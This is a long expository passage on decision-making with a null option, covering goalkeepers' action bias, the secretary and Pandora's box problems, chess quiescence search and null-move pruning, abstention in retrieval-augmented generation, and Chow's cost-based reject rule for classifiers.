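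Bar-Eli and colleagues attribute goalkeepers' frequent dives on penalty kicks to *action bias*, a tendency to act when doing nothing would be better. Because goalkeepers normally dive, conceding a goal may feel worse after standing still than after diving. Goalkeepers can stand still, but they undervalue this null option and so over-commit. Action bias is also a concern with coding agents.

The figure of one third is weak evidence for staying, because it comes from six saves in 18 attempts, and ten of those kicks went to the centre, a much larger share than usual. The goalkeepers may have been lucky or read the kicker well. A fairer comparison uses the overall mix of kicks, of which 29% went to the centre. Goalkeepers who stayed saved six of the ten central kicks, so always staying would save about 0.6 × 29%, or 17%, of all kicks. Always diving left would save 12% and always diving right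 11%. Staying would lose its advantage if the true save rate on central kicks were below 43%, and a sample of ten is too small to rule that out.

Kickers can also adapt. If goalkeepers stayed in the middle more often, kickers would aim at the corners more often, and the 17% save rate for staying would fall. The share of central kicks also varies between datasets. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose found in 2002 that only 17% of 459 penalties in the French and Italian leagues went to the middle. With that share of central kicks, staying would save about 10% of penalties, and diving might well be the better choice.

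Even if diving concedes more goals than standing still, it could still be rational for the goalkeeper, because fans and managers may forgive a dive in the wrong direction more readily than a failure to move. In that case, the goalkeeper would be trying to avoid blame, while the team wants to concede fewer goals.

### Too much inaction

In other situations, people tend to do nothing. In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but kill some children. A vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000 would save lives overall, yet many participants would accept it only if it killed far fewer. Psychologists call this *omission bias*, a preference for harm caused by inaction over harm caused by action. Bar-Eli and colleagues see the goalkeepers as the reverse case, because the norm for them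 is to act.

*Status quo bias* is a related tendency to favour whatever is already in place. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1988 that people chose an option more often when a question described it as the current arrangement. They found the same tendency in Harvard employees' choices of health plan. Such behaviour need not be a mistake, since switching takes effort and a person who follows Bewley's rule would also keep the current option when the alternatives are hard to evaluate.

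People will even pay to put off a decision. In another of Tversky and Shafir's experiments, students imagined being offered a cheap holiday in Hawaii just after a difficult exam. Among those who imagined passing, 54% would buy it, as would 57% of those who imagined failing. Among those who did not yet know their result, only 32% would buy it, and 61% would pay $5 to keep the offer open until they found out. Tversky and Shafir concluded that many students were paying for information that would not affect their choice. However, each version went to a different group, so some students may have wanted the trip only if they passed and others only if they failed, in which case waiting would have been worth the fee to them.

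Seven experiments in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (2015) give clearer evidence of excessive delay. People deferred important decisions more often than unimportant ones, even when waiting brought no material benefit and cost them money. Importance made no difference when one option was clearly the best.

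## Search that may stop, pass or return nothing

The shoppers and goalkeepers could see all their options at once, but a searcher finds options one at a time, usually by spending time, effort or money. The searcher can therefore do nothing in two ways, by stopping the search or by ending it without taking anything. Many standard search procedures leave out one of the two.

### The last applicant

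In the *secretary problem*, a manager interviews n applicants for one job, in random order. After each interview she must hire the applicant or reject them for good, knowing only how the applicants so far compare with each other. She succeeds only if she hires the best of all n. According to *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* (Ferguson, 1989), the problem first appeared in print in 1960, in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column.

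Her best strategy is to reject the first r applicants, however good they are, and then hire the first one who beats everyone before. Suppose the best applicant comes later, in position j. The manager will hire them unless she has already hired someone else, so the best of the first j − 1 applicants must be among the r she rejected at the start. This has probability r/(j − 1). The best applicant is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance of success is

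(1/n) × [r/r + r/(r + 1) + … + r/(n − 1)].

For large n, the probability of hiring the best applicant is close to −x ln x, where x = r/n is the share of applicants rejected at the start. This probability peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when x is also 1/e. With 100 applicants, the manager should reject the first 37, and she will then hire the best one about 37% of the time.

But the best applicant also has a 37% chance of being among those first 37. In that case no later applicant can be better, so the manager keeps rejecting people until she reaches the end. In Gardner's version, a game with numbers on slips of paper, a player who turns over every slip must take the last one. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Hill (2009) describes someone choosing a spouse who must marry the hundredth candidate after turning down the first 99.

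The last applicant in these runs is almost a random pick. *The Secretary Problem* (Ruskeepää, 2013) quotes a book by H. W. Lewis that calls the hundredth candidate "on average, just average". The hundredth candidate is slightly worse, with an average rank of 51 against 50.5 for someone picked at random from all 100, because the best candidate has already gone.

The forced ending does no harm by the manager's own standard, because once she has rejected the best applicant, hiring someone else counts the same as hiring nobody. The ending matters if a bad hire is worse than no hire. Suppose the best applicant is worth 1, anyone else is worth −1, and hiring nobody is worth 0. UCLA's *Solutions to the Exercises of Chapter 1* shows that the manager should then reject the first n/√e of the n applicants, about 61%, before she considers hiring. The table gives the results for a large number of applicants.

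| Rule | Hires the best | Hires someone else | Hires nobody | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject 37%, then take the last if nobody qualifies | 37% | 63% | 0% | −0.26 |
| Reject 37%, then hire nobody if nobody qualifies | 37% | 26% | 37% | +0.10 |
| Reject 61%, then hire nobody if nobody qualifies | 30% | 9% | 61% | +0.21 |

Most of the gain comes from being able to turn down the last applicant. The rest comes from setting a higher standard much earlier in the search, which a manager can do if she is allowed to hire nobody. She makes far fewer bad hires but has a somewhat smaller chance of getting the best person.

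An empty desk may have a cost too. Sofronov, Rymaszewska and Szajowski (2026), in *Holistic Decision-Making in Stopping Problems*, put a price on all three outcomes: a reward α for the right choice, a penalty β for a wrong one and a penalty γ for no choice. The share to reject at the start is then

exp(−(α + γ)/(α + β)).

When a wrong choice and no choice are equally bad, the exponent is −1 and the formula gives the familiar 37%. Setting α = β = 1 and γ = 0 gives the 61% in the table.

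One of their examples is a donated organ that doctors must match to a patient. A poor match may lead to rejection, but if the doctors wait too long, they lose the chance to transplant the organ. If a wasted organ is half as bad as a poor match, and a poor match is as bad as a good one is good, the formula gives 47% as the share of patients to reject at the start. Sánchez Galán (2026) shows in *Asymptotic Rounding Laws for Optimal Thresholds in Secretary Problems* that the probability of choosing nobody equals this share. The rule would therefore waste 47% of organs, which may prompt the doctors to ask whether a wasted organ is really only half as bad as a poor match.

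### When to stop looking

Real searchers can sometimes return to an option they passed over. After his first wife died in 1611, the astronomer Johannes Kepler considered eleven candidates for a second marriage. As Ferguson tells it, Kepler was strongly drawn to the fifth, but his friends persuaded him to propose to the fourth, who turned him down because he had waited too long. He eventually married the fifth.

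Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, studied searches in which every earlier option remains available. A searcher called Pandora faces several closed boxes. She knows the cost of opening each box and the probabilities of the prizes it might hold, but has to open it to see its prize. She can stop at any time and keep the best prize she has found. She starts with a fallback reward, which she can take if she opens nothing or finds nothing better.

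Suppose the best thing she has so far is worth y. If she opens a box with prize X and cost c, she keeps y or swaps it for X, whichever is better. On average she gains E[max(0, X − y)] from the chance to swap, and she pays c for it. The more she already has, the less that chance is worth. The *reservation value* z of the box is the point at which the gain just covers the cost:

c = E[max(0, X − z)].

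Opening the box pays if Pandora has less than z, and not if she has more.

Suppose a box costs 10 to open and contains 100 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Its reservation value solves 10 = 0.2 × (100 − z), which gives z = 50. If Pandora has nothing, she should open the box, because she pays 10 for a prize worth 20 on average. If she has an outside option worth 60, a prize of 100 would improve on it by only 40, and a 20% chance of gaining 40 is worth 8, which is less than the cost of 10. Opening the box would leave her with 58 on average, so she should stop and take the 60.

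A searcher who ignored the outside option, or counted it as zero, would open this box every time. Weitzman says zero is a natural fallback in many applications, such as shopping, where the buyer can go without the product. For someone with a job, the fallback is the value of keeping it, and they will spend too much on the search if they leave that out.

With several boxes, Pandora should open them in descending order of reservation value and stop once her best prize exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed. Weitzman's main example is a company that could research two new production processes. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) gives a version without time delays. Process A costs 15 to research and will save either 55 or 100, with equal probability. Process B costs 20 and will save 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise.

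The company should start with B because its reservation value is 140 and A's is 70, even though A costs less to research, has a higher average saving and cannot fail completely. If B succeeds, the company can skip A and avoid its research cost of 15. Starting with B is worth 78 on average, while starting with A is worth 75, because the company would then research B whatever A turned out to save.

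These figures assume that the company's current process saves nothing. If the current process saved 80, the company should research B but not A. If it saved 150, the company should research neither.

A box's reservation value does not depend on how bad its bad outcomes are, provided Pandora can refuse the contents after opening it. If the first box held a loss of 1,000 instead of nothing, its reservation value would still be 50, because she could refuse the loss and keep what she had. If she had to accept the contents, she would lose 790 on average by opening the same box.

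Sometimes a searcher can also take an option without inspecting it first. *Pandoras box* considers a student who has a place at a school worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. A visit costs 0.25 and reveals the value. The reservation value is 4, so a student whose alternative is worth more than 4 should neither visit nor enrol. If the alternative is worth between 2 and 4, the student should visit and then decide. If it is worth less than 2, a student who can enrol without visiting should do so, because a visit is too unlikely to change the decision to be worth the cost.

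According to Beyhaghi and Cai, letting a searcher take boxes unopened makes the general problem of finding the best strategy NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. They also describe searches in which the searcher must take each prize immediately or lose it. In these searches, a simple threshold rule earns on average at least half as much as the best possible strategy.

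Weitzman's rule also requires Pandora to know the odds. Suppose she has 40 and believes the first box has a 20% chance of holding 100, when the true chance is 10%. She opens it expecting to finish with 42 on average, but the true average is 36, so she would have done better to stop. Her fallback was available and she valued it correctly, but she overestimated the box. If she estimates many boxes and opens the one that looks best, the optimizer's curse makes this error more likely.

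### Standing pat in chess

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead. It tries each legal move, each reply and so on to a fixed depth, assuming that both players choose the moves that score best for them. At the end of each line it applies a *static evaluation*, a quick estimate of who is ahead based largely on the pieces left on the board. A pawn is usually worth 1, a knight 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9.

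This estimate can be badly wrong if the line stops in the middle of an exchange. Suppose the last move the program examines is a queen taking a pawn. The static evaluation shows a gain of one pawn, but if another piece defends that pawn, the opponent will take the queen on the next move, which the program hasn't examined.

Programs deal with this by running a *quiescence search* at the end of each line. It follows captures, and sometimes a few other forcing moves, until the position is quiet enough to evaluate. But a search that considers only captures is forced to choose one of them. Suppose material is level and the only capture available is the queen taking a defended pawn, which wins 1 and loses 9, for a score of −8. A search that had to capture would score this level position as eight pawns down, and the program might then avoid a good line.

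The solution is a null option called *standing pat*. The program evaluates the position before trying any captures, and the player to move may accept that score. In the example, the score becomes the larger of 0 and −8, which is 0. The Chessprogramming wiki traces the term to poker, where a player who stands pat plays their hand without drawing more cards. Course notes in UC Irvine's *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999) call this option a "pass" move and say that a quiescence search must include it.

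Chess does not allow a player to pass. A programmer named Roberto explains in an archived forum post that standing pat makes up for the moves the search leaves out. A player with a badly placed queen could also move a rook or push a pawn, but the quiescence search doesn't look at such moves. At least one of them usually keeps the position about as good as it was, so the static evaluation is a reasonable lower bound on what the player can achieve.

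Standing pat keeps the search from choosing bad captures, but it can also make the search miss a threat. If the opponent is attacking two of the player's pieces and the player can save only one, the static evaluation still counts both, so standing pat makes the position look better than it is.

Standing pat also saves a lot of work. If the stand-pat score is already high enough to settle the comparison with another line, the program does not need to examine any captures. The Chessprogramming wiki estimates that 50% to 90% of the positions a program examines are in quiescence search.

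### Null-move pruning and zugzwang

Chess programs also use an imaginary pass to avoid examining positions in depth. Suppose a program has found that the opponent can hold the player to a one-pawn advantage by choosing a certain move early in the line. The opponent will avoid any other move that leads to a position worth more to the player, so the program doesn't need to calculate how much more. This limit, here one pawn, is called beta (β). The program saves time by detecting early that a position's value exceeds β.

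*Null-move pruning* tests this by giving the opponent a free move. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2008), in *Verified Null-Move Pruning*, describe the steps.

1. The program makes sure that the player is not in check and that the previous move was not also a pass.
2. It passes, so that the opponent moves next with every piece where it was.
3. It searches from there to a smaller depth than usual. If it had 10 moves left to examine, counting each player's moves separately, an ordinary move would leave 9. After a pass with a reduction of R = 2, it examines only 7.
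4. If the player's score is still at least β, the program drops the position. If not, it searches the player's real moves in the normal way.

Suppose the player is a rook ahead, an advantage of 5. The player passes, and the opponent uses the free move to win a knight, which leaves the player 2 ahead, still above the limit of 1. A real move should do at least as well as passing, so the program stops searching this position.

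A larger reduction (R) saves more time but misses more solutions. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu ran their program on 138 tactical puzzles at a depth of 10. With R = 1 it examined 11.0 billion positions and solved 71 puzzles, with R = 2 it examined 1.9 billion and solved 66, and with R = 3 it examined 0.9 billion and solved 65. They also report that programs that discard unpromising lines early had won every World Computer Chess Championship since 1992, and that null-move pruning was the most popular way of doing so.

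Null-move pruning assumes that the best legal move is always better than a pass. This is true in most chess positions, because the player can use the move to improve something. The exception is *zugzwang*, a position in which every legal move is worse than passing.

For example, suppose White has a pawn on d7, one square from becoming a queen, and a king on e6 that protects it. Black has only a king, on d8, where it blocks the pawn. If it is Black's turn, the king has one legal move, to c7. White then plays the king to e7, promotes the pawn and wins. If it were White's turn, White would have to give up the pawn or leave Black with no legal move, and both lead to a draw.

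Black therefore loses if it is Black's turn to move, but the game would be a draw if Black could pass. Null-move pruning lets Black pass and finds the draw. If a draw is enough to reach β, the program stops searching the position and scores it as at least a draw, although it is lost. The program may then choose moves for Black that lead to that position. Unlike the cat-and-dog classifier, which lacked a null option it needed, the program includes a null option in its calculation that the player will not have.

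How much this matters depends on the game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that passing is legal in Go, so a Go player never has to make a harmful move. Zugzwang plays a larger part in Othello than in chess, and Othello programs either omit null moves or use them differently.

Chess programs usually switch off null-move pruning in endgames where a player has little left besides a king and pawns, since zugzwang is most common there. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Double Null Move* describes another remedy, Vincent Diepeveen's 1997 proposal to allow two passes in a row. In the example, Black passes and White may then pass too, so it is Black's turn again in the same position. If the remaining search is deep enough to show that Black must now step aside and lose, White's pass has refuted Black's and the program does not prune the position. The extra searching probably takes too much time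 to be worthwhile in the middle of a game, when zugzwang is rare.

David-Tabibi and Netanyahu's own solution is to check the result of the pass against real moves. When the pass gives a score of at least β, the program also searches the legal moves, one level shallower than usual. If none of them reaches β, the position is a zugzwang, and the program searches it again at full depth. To limit the extra searching, it skips this check in the positions that follow and prunes there as usual.

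With R = 3, the checked version solved 71 of the 138 puzzles and examined 1.4 billion positions. Ordinary pruning with R = 1 also solved 71, but examined about eight times as many positions. On 434 problems that called for checkmate in four moves, the checked version solved 431, while ordinary pruning solved 385 with R = 2 and 379 with R = 3. In 100 games between two copies of the program, the copy with checking scored 68.5 points against the copy using ordinary pruning with R = 2.

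Little of this improvement can have come from zugzwang, because the test sets left out positions in which either side had only a king and pawns. The check mostly caught threats that the shallow search after a pass had missed. The pass itself was usually a fair substitute for a real move, but the program had not searched far enough ahead to score it properly.

### Retrieval without a relevant match

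A search through documents also tends to end in a forced choice. A typical system scores each passage in a collection by its similarity to the query, then returns the five or ten highest-scoring passages. If the collection contains nothing on the subject, the system still returns that many passages, even though none are relevant.

This causes particular trouble in *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a language model writes an answer from the retrieved passages. Suppose an employee asks a company's chatbot how much parental leave staff in Norway get, but the handbook covers only Britain. The top match will probably be the page on British parental leave, which closely resembles the question and contains a number of weeks. The model may then give that number as the answer for Norway.

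One way to add a null option is to set a score cut-off, say 0.70, and return only the passages that score above it, or nothing if none do. The right cut-off depends on the size of the collection. Suppose the scores of irrelevant passages are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.10. With 1,000 irrelevant passages, there is a 3% chance that at least one scores above 0.70, while with a million, about 32 will on average.

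The designers could raise the cut-off to 0.85, which would reduce the chance of a false match in the larger collection to 2%. But suppose the passage that answers a question scores 0.75 on average, with the same standard deviation. Raising the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.85 would then reduce the share of these passages the system keeps from 69% to 16%, so it would return nothing for most of the questions it could have helped with. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better scoring method would separate the two groups more clearly.

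A similarity cut-off would also do little for the employee asking about Norway, because the British page is similar to the question but does not contain the answer. The second place for a null option is therefore the language model, which can read the passages and reply that they do not answer the question. Benchmarks of unanswerable questions test whether models do this.

*Sufficient Context* (2024) used an automatic rater to label whether the text retrieved for each question contained enough information to answer it, and examined how models' answers differed between the two cases. The models often gave made-up answers even when the text was sufficient. When it was insufficient, they still answered correctly in many cases, which can happen when a model learned the answer in training or can work out what is missing.

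Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would therefore lose correct answers and leave other errors in place. Suppose the text is insufficient for 40 questions out of 100, and the model would answer 15 of those correctly. Abstaining on all 40 prevents 25 wrong answers and loses 15 right ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The errors among the other 60 questions remain.

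*Sufficient Context* instead tested *selective generation*, in which the system decides whether to give the model's answer to each question, based partly on signals about the input. In tests with the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families, this reduced made-up answers by 2% to 10% among the questions answered. The improvement is modest, and it has to be read together with coverage, the share of questions answered, because it excludes those on which the system abstained.

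The tests used question-answering datasets and models from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ for current models. They also did not compare how often different retrieval methods find sufficient text. The rater answered only yes or no, and the paper suggests developing one that gives a score, which systems could use to rank retrieved passages. Such a score could also serve as a cut-off. It would suit the question about Norway better than similarity does, because the British page should score low for sufficiency however closely its wording matches the question.

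## Chow's rule for rejecting uncertain cases

A cut-off on the probability of being right follows directly from the losses assigned to each outcome, unlike a cut-off on similarity. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked this out for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on business documents. A smudged character could resemble two digits, so Chow's 1957 paper let the machine reject it, for example so that a person could read it instead. A second paper, from 1970, put the rule in the form people use today. Agrawala reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

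### From costs to a threshold

Suppose an error costs 1, a rejection costs d and a correct answer costs nothing. If the most probable class has probability p, choosing it costs 1 − p on average, and choosing any other class costs at least as much. Rejecting the case costs d. The system should therefore reject when 1 − p is greater than d, or in other words when

p < 1 − d.

Chow's rule is to answer or reject, whichever has the lower expected loss. If a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, the system should answer when it is at least 80% sure and reject otherwise. Provided the probabilities are right, no other rule can have a lower average loss, because this one picks the better option in every case.

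With K classes, the top probability is at least 1/K, so a system should never reject if d is greater than 1 − 1/K. For a cat-or-dog classifier, rejection is therefore useful only if its penalty is less than half the penalty for an error.

The 1957 paper also allows a correct answer to have a cost or a benefit. If a correct answer costs W_c, a rejection W_r and an error W_m, the threshold is

(W_m − W_r)/(W_m − W_c).

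This formula applies to an exam that gives 1 point for a correct answer, deducts L points for a wrong one and gives nothing for a blank. Points are negative costs, so the costs are −1 for a correct answer, 0 for a blank and L for a wrong answer, and the threshold is L/(1 + L). The expected score gives the same result. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when p exceeds L/(1 + L).

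| Penalty L | Abstention threshold | Equivalent d | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.25 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.1 | −3.0 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty (L = 0), abstaining never beats a guess, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Many tests of language models use this scoring. The SAT used to deduct a quarter point for each wrong answer, which gave a threshold of 20%.

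Some errors are worse than others. Chow remarks that misreading a 4 as an asterisk may matter less than misreading it as a 9. When errors differ in severity, the system should calculate the expected loss of each possible answer and reject if they all exceed the loss from rejecting. Suppose a screening program can label a patient healthy, label them ill or refer them to a doctor. A missed illness has a loss of 10, a false alarm 1 and a referral 0.2. If the probability of illness is q, the expected loss is 10q for "healthy" and 1 − q for "ill". The program should therefore label the patient healthy when q is below 2%, label them ill when it is above 80%, and refer them otherwise.

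### A worked example

Suppose a classifier handles three kinds of case, and a rejection has a loss of 0.2. The top probability is 0.95 in 60% of cases, 0.70 in 30% and 0.55 in 10%. The threshold is 0.80, so the classifier should answer the first group and reject the other two.

| Rule | Coverage | Selective risk | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 16.5% | 0.165 |
| Reject only the 0.55 group | 90% | 13.3% | 0.14 |
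| Reject the 0.55 and 0.70 groups | 60% | 5% | 0.11 |
| Reject everything | 0% | – | 0.20 |

Under forced choice, the average loss is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.165. Under Chow's rule, the last two terms become 0.4 × 0.2, so the total falls to 0.11.

Out of 100 cases, the rule rejects 40, of which the classifier would have answered 26.5 correctly and 13.5 incorrectly on average. Rejecting them incurs a total loss of 8, while answering them would have incurred an average loss of 13.5. Someone who later checked the rejected cases would find more over-abstentions than prevented errors, but the classifier could not tell which were which when it rejected them.

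Rejecting every case gives a higher loss here than answering every case, but it is still a useful benchmark, because a system with an average loss above d per case is worse than having no classifier. *Probability Contracts* (2026), which applies Chow's rule to probabilities reported by language models, uses this benchmark for that reason.

### The error-reject curve

An *error-reject curve* plots the share of all cases that a system gets wrong against the share it rejects. In the example, the classifier gets 16.5% of cases wrong if it rejects none, 12% if it rejects the least certain 10%, and 3% if it rejects 40%. (Dividing that 3% by the coverage of 60% gives the selective risk of 5%.)

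The first rejections prevent the most errors. Each rejection prevents 0.45 errors on average in the 0.55 group, 0.30 in the 0.70 group, and only 0.05 in the 0.95 group. If a rejection counts as 0.2 errors, it makes sense to reject only the first two groups. Chow proved a general version of this in 1970. The slope of the curve is −t at a threshold of 1 − t, so rejecting slightly more cases prevents t errors per extra rejection. The best point on the curve is where t equals d, the number of errors a rejection counts as.

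Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone. If R(s) is the share of cases the system rejects at a threshold of 1 − s, the error rate at a threshold of 1 − t is

E(t) = ∫₀ᵗ R(s) ds − t R(t).

In the example, the classifier rejects every case when s is below 0.05 and 40% of cases when s is between 0.05 and 0.30. At t = 0.2, the formula gives 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.03, which matches the 3% above.

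This calculation needs no correct labels, which was attractive because someone usually has to inspect a machine's answers to find its errors. But its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the classifier's probabilities. Chow suggested comparing the calculated curve with one measured on labelled cases. If the classifier got 8% of cases wrong at this threshold instead of the calculated 3%, its designers would know that its probabilities were unreliable.

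### Limits on risk or coverage

The loss from a rejection can be hard to quantify. A hospital may not be able to measure a missed tumour and ten minutes of a radiologist's time in the same units. It might instead limit the error rate among the scans the program classifies, or limit the share of scans its radiologists review to 20%.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three ways of stating the problem.

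- **Fixed rejection cost:** minimise the average cost of errors and rejections, as Chow did.
- **Bounded risk:** answer as many cases as possible while keeping the selective risk below a limit.
- **Bounded coverage:** make the selective risk as low as possible while answering at least a given share of cases.

They proved that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which answers when the expected loss is below a threshold and rejects when it is above. When all errors are equally bad, any other rule can be improved by swapping cases. For example, if a system answers a case it is 60% likely to get right and rejects an equally common one it is 90% likely to get right, answering the second instead of the first lowers the risk without changing the coverage.

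A classifier may need to choose at random which cases exactly at the threshold to answer. Suppose the classifier in the example must answer at least 80% of cases. It should answer the whole 0.95 group and a random two-thirds of the 0.70 group, since the cases in that group are all equally uncertain. Its selective risk is then 11.25%. If it must instead keep its selective risk to 10%, it should answer only half of the 0.70 group, for a coverage of 75%.

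In the second result, the 10% limit applies to the average error, so the classifier can answer some questions with a 30% chance of error because its error rate on the easy cases is below 10%. A designer who set the confidence threshold at 90% to meet this limit would have the classifier answer only 60% of cases and abstain more than necessary. The limits also imply a penalty for rejection, which is 0.30 for a system that answers only some of the 0.70 group.

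The average error rate can be low even when the error rate in one class is high. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) notes that Chow's rule minimises a combination of the average error and rejection rates, but does not guarantee against high error probabilities. For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 scans show a tumour, and the program can't tell the scans apart, so it gives each one a 1% chance of showing a tumour. If both kinds of error count equally, it will classify every scan as healthy, which is right 99% of the time but misses every tumour.

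A higher penalty for missed tumours would fix this. The designers can instead limit the error rate within each class. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) does this with two thresholds on a classifier's score. The system chooses one class for scores above the upper threshold and the other for scores below the lower one, and abstains in between.

### Ambiguity and novelty

Chow's rule is designed for *ambiguity rejection*, such as rejecting a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog. More training data may not help with such cases because, as Hendrickx and colleagues note, the two classes may overlap in the features the system can measure. *Novelty rejection*, such as rejecting a chair, requires information that the cat and dog probabilities do not contain.

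Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, explains that Chow assumed the system knew every class. The classifier's 73% for "cat" is only the first factor in the probability that Chow's rule needs, which is

P(cat) = P(cat, given a known class) × P(known class).

If there is only a 1% chance that the picture shows either animal, the probability of a cat is 0.73 × 0.01, or about 0.7%, so Chow's rule would reject the chair at any reasonable threshold. The rule still works, but the classifier supplies the wrong probability.

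Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) show in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that a cut-off on the top probability can fail badly when a picture may show something outside the known classes. Suppose a classifier trained on ten classes gives each one a probability of 10% for some picture. Those probabilities are the same whether the chance that the picture shows something else is 1% or 99%, so the cut-off treats both cases the same way.

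The top probability can be higher for an input that is less likely to belong to any of the classifier's classes. Suppose one picture has a 40% chance of showing a cat, a 40% chance of showing a dog and a 20% chance of showing something else. For a second picture, the chances are 40%, 5% and 55%. A classifier that considers only cats and dogs gives "cat" a probability of 50% for the first picture and 89% for the second. With a threshold of 80%, it rejects the first and answers "cat" for the second, although the second is much more likely to show neither animal.

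Dalitz argues that adding "unknown" as an ordinary class does not solve this, because nobody can estimate from the training data what unknown things look like. One alternative is to measure how far a case lies from the training examples. A *nearest-neighbour classifier* might find the five training pictures most similar to a new one and take the share of cats among them as the probability of a cat. If all five are cats, this gives 100%, even if none of them looks much like the new picture. A separate limit on the average distance to those five pictures can be used to reject such a case. Dalitz tested confidence measures for nearest-neighbour classifiers on two historic prints. They worked well for finding broken and touching characters but were less reliable for specks and other noise.

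A system can also combine the two kinds of rejection in a single rule. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best way to do this. Let r be the probability of error if the case belongs to a known class, and π the share of all cases that are novel. Let g be the number of times more common such a case is among novel cases than among known ones. If answering a novel case costs 1 and rejecting it costs nothing, the system should reject when

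r + g × π/(1 − π) > d.

With no novel cases, π is zero and the combined rule is Chow's rule. Suppose instead that 5% of cases are novel and d = 0.2. A picture with a top probability of 95% has r = 0.05, so Chow's rule would always answer it. The combined rule rejects it if g is above 2.85.

In one test on synthetic data, a system had to accept at least 70% of known cases and at most 20% of novel ones. A cut-off on r alone could not meet both limits. A cut-off on g alone met them with an error rate of 15.7% on the known cases it accepted, and combining the two reduced this to 13.3%. Outside such tests, g is hard to estimate because designers rarely have a representative sample of the novel cases their system will meet.

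### When the probabilities are wrong

Errors in the probabilities matter only if they put a case on the wrong side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. This is one reason some methods train a system to reject directly, without estimating probabilities.

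Near the threshold, even moderate errors in the estimated probabilities can make Chow's rule perform worse than a rule with a separate threshold for each class. Suppose the threshold should be 80%, but a classifier overestimates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points when it answers "cat" and underestimates it by 10 points when it answers "dog". It should reject a "cat" at 85%, which is really 75%, and accept a "dog" at 75%, which is really 85%. No single threshold does both, because one low enough to accept the dog will also accept the cat. Thresholds of 90% for cats and 70% for dogs give the right decision every time.

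Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, proposed using a separate rejection threshold for each class. They report a proof that, for any rejection rate, some set of these thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single threshold. This is unsurprising, since a designer can always set all the thresholds to the same value. In practice, the benefit depends on whether the designer can find better thresholds from limited data.

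Fumera and colleagues tested class-specific thresholds on images of farmland near Feltwell, England, classifying pixels into five types, such as carrots, potatoes and bare soil. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, these thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at every rejection rate, and a neural network gave similar results. However, they chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 pixels they used to measure accuracy. This favours the method with five thresholds to adjust instead of one, so the test probably overstates the improvement.

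In *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, Tortorella (2000) sets two thresholds on a classifier's scores without treating the scores as probabilities. The method counts how many labelled cases of each class fall on either side of each possible threshold, then picks the pair with the best average payoff. In a test on diagnosing diabetes, it rejected some cases under three of seven sets of payoffs, the three with the largest penalties for errors. Tortorella reports that rejection improved the result in all three, but the payoffs with rejection appear to leave out the weighting by class size that the payoffs without rejection include. With the same weighting, rejection raises the average payoff from −40 to about −11 under the largest of the three penalties, but lowers it from about 9 to 5 under the smallest. Tortorella set the thresholds using only about 77 patients, which may be too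 few.

Thresholds calculated directly from the costs avoid this problem, and they can work well if the probabilities are good. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), the cost-based threshold gave one well-calibrated model an average cost of 0.248 per item, compared with 0.234 for a threshold fitted to labelled data. For another model, with errors 100 times as costly as rejections, the cost-based threshold did better, at 0.59 compared with 0.90. That difference is weak evidence, because among 1,000 items the cost-based threshold accepted one error and the fitted threshold accepted five.

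With costs of 100 to 1, the cost-based threshold is 99%. If the second model's probabilities were exactly right, at least 99% of the answers it gave would be correct on average. Accuracy fell below 99% in 29% of the repeated data splits used to test this.

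## Learning when to abstain from data

Chow's rule needs the probability that an answer is right, but a designer usually has only a trained classifier and some labelled examples. The designer can use the examples to find a confidence cut-off that keeps errors rare. They can also use them to train a system to abstain directly, or to pass a case to a person who is more likely to get it right.

### A confidence cut-off with a guarantee

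Suppose a hospital wants an error rate of at most 2% among the scans its program classifies. It could try many cut-offs on labelled scans that were not used to train the program, then use the lowest one that meets this limit. But this favours cut-offs that did well on those scans by luck, much as picking the highest estimate favours overestimated proposals.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) corrects for this. Its method takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, m labelled held-out examples, a target error rate and a small probability δ of missing the target. It returns a cut-off in four steps.

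1. Sort the held-out examples by confidence.
2. Put the cut-off in the middle of the list. Count the n examples above it and the k errors among them.
3. Find the error rate b at which k or fewer errors in n answers would have a probability of only δ/⌈log₂ m⌉. The true error rate is unlikely to be higher than b.
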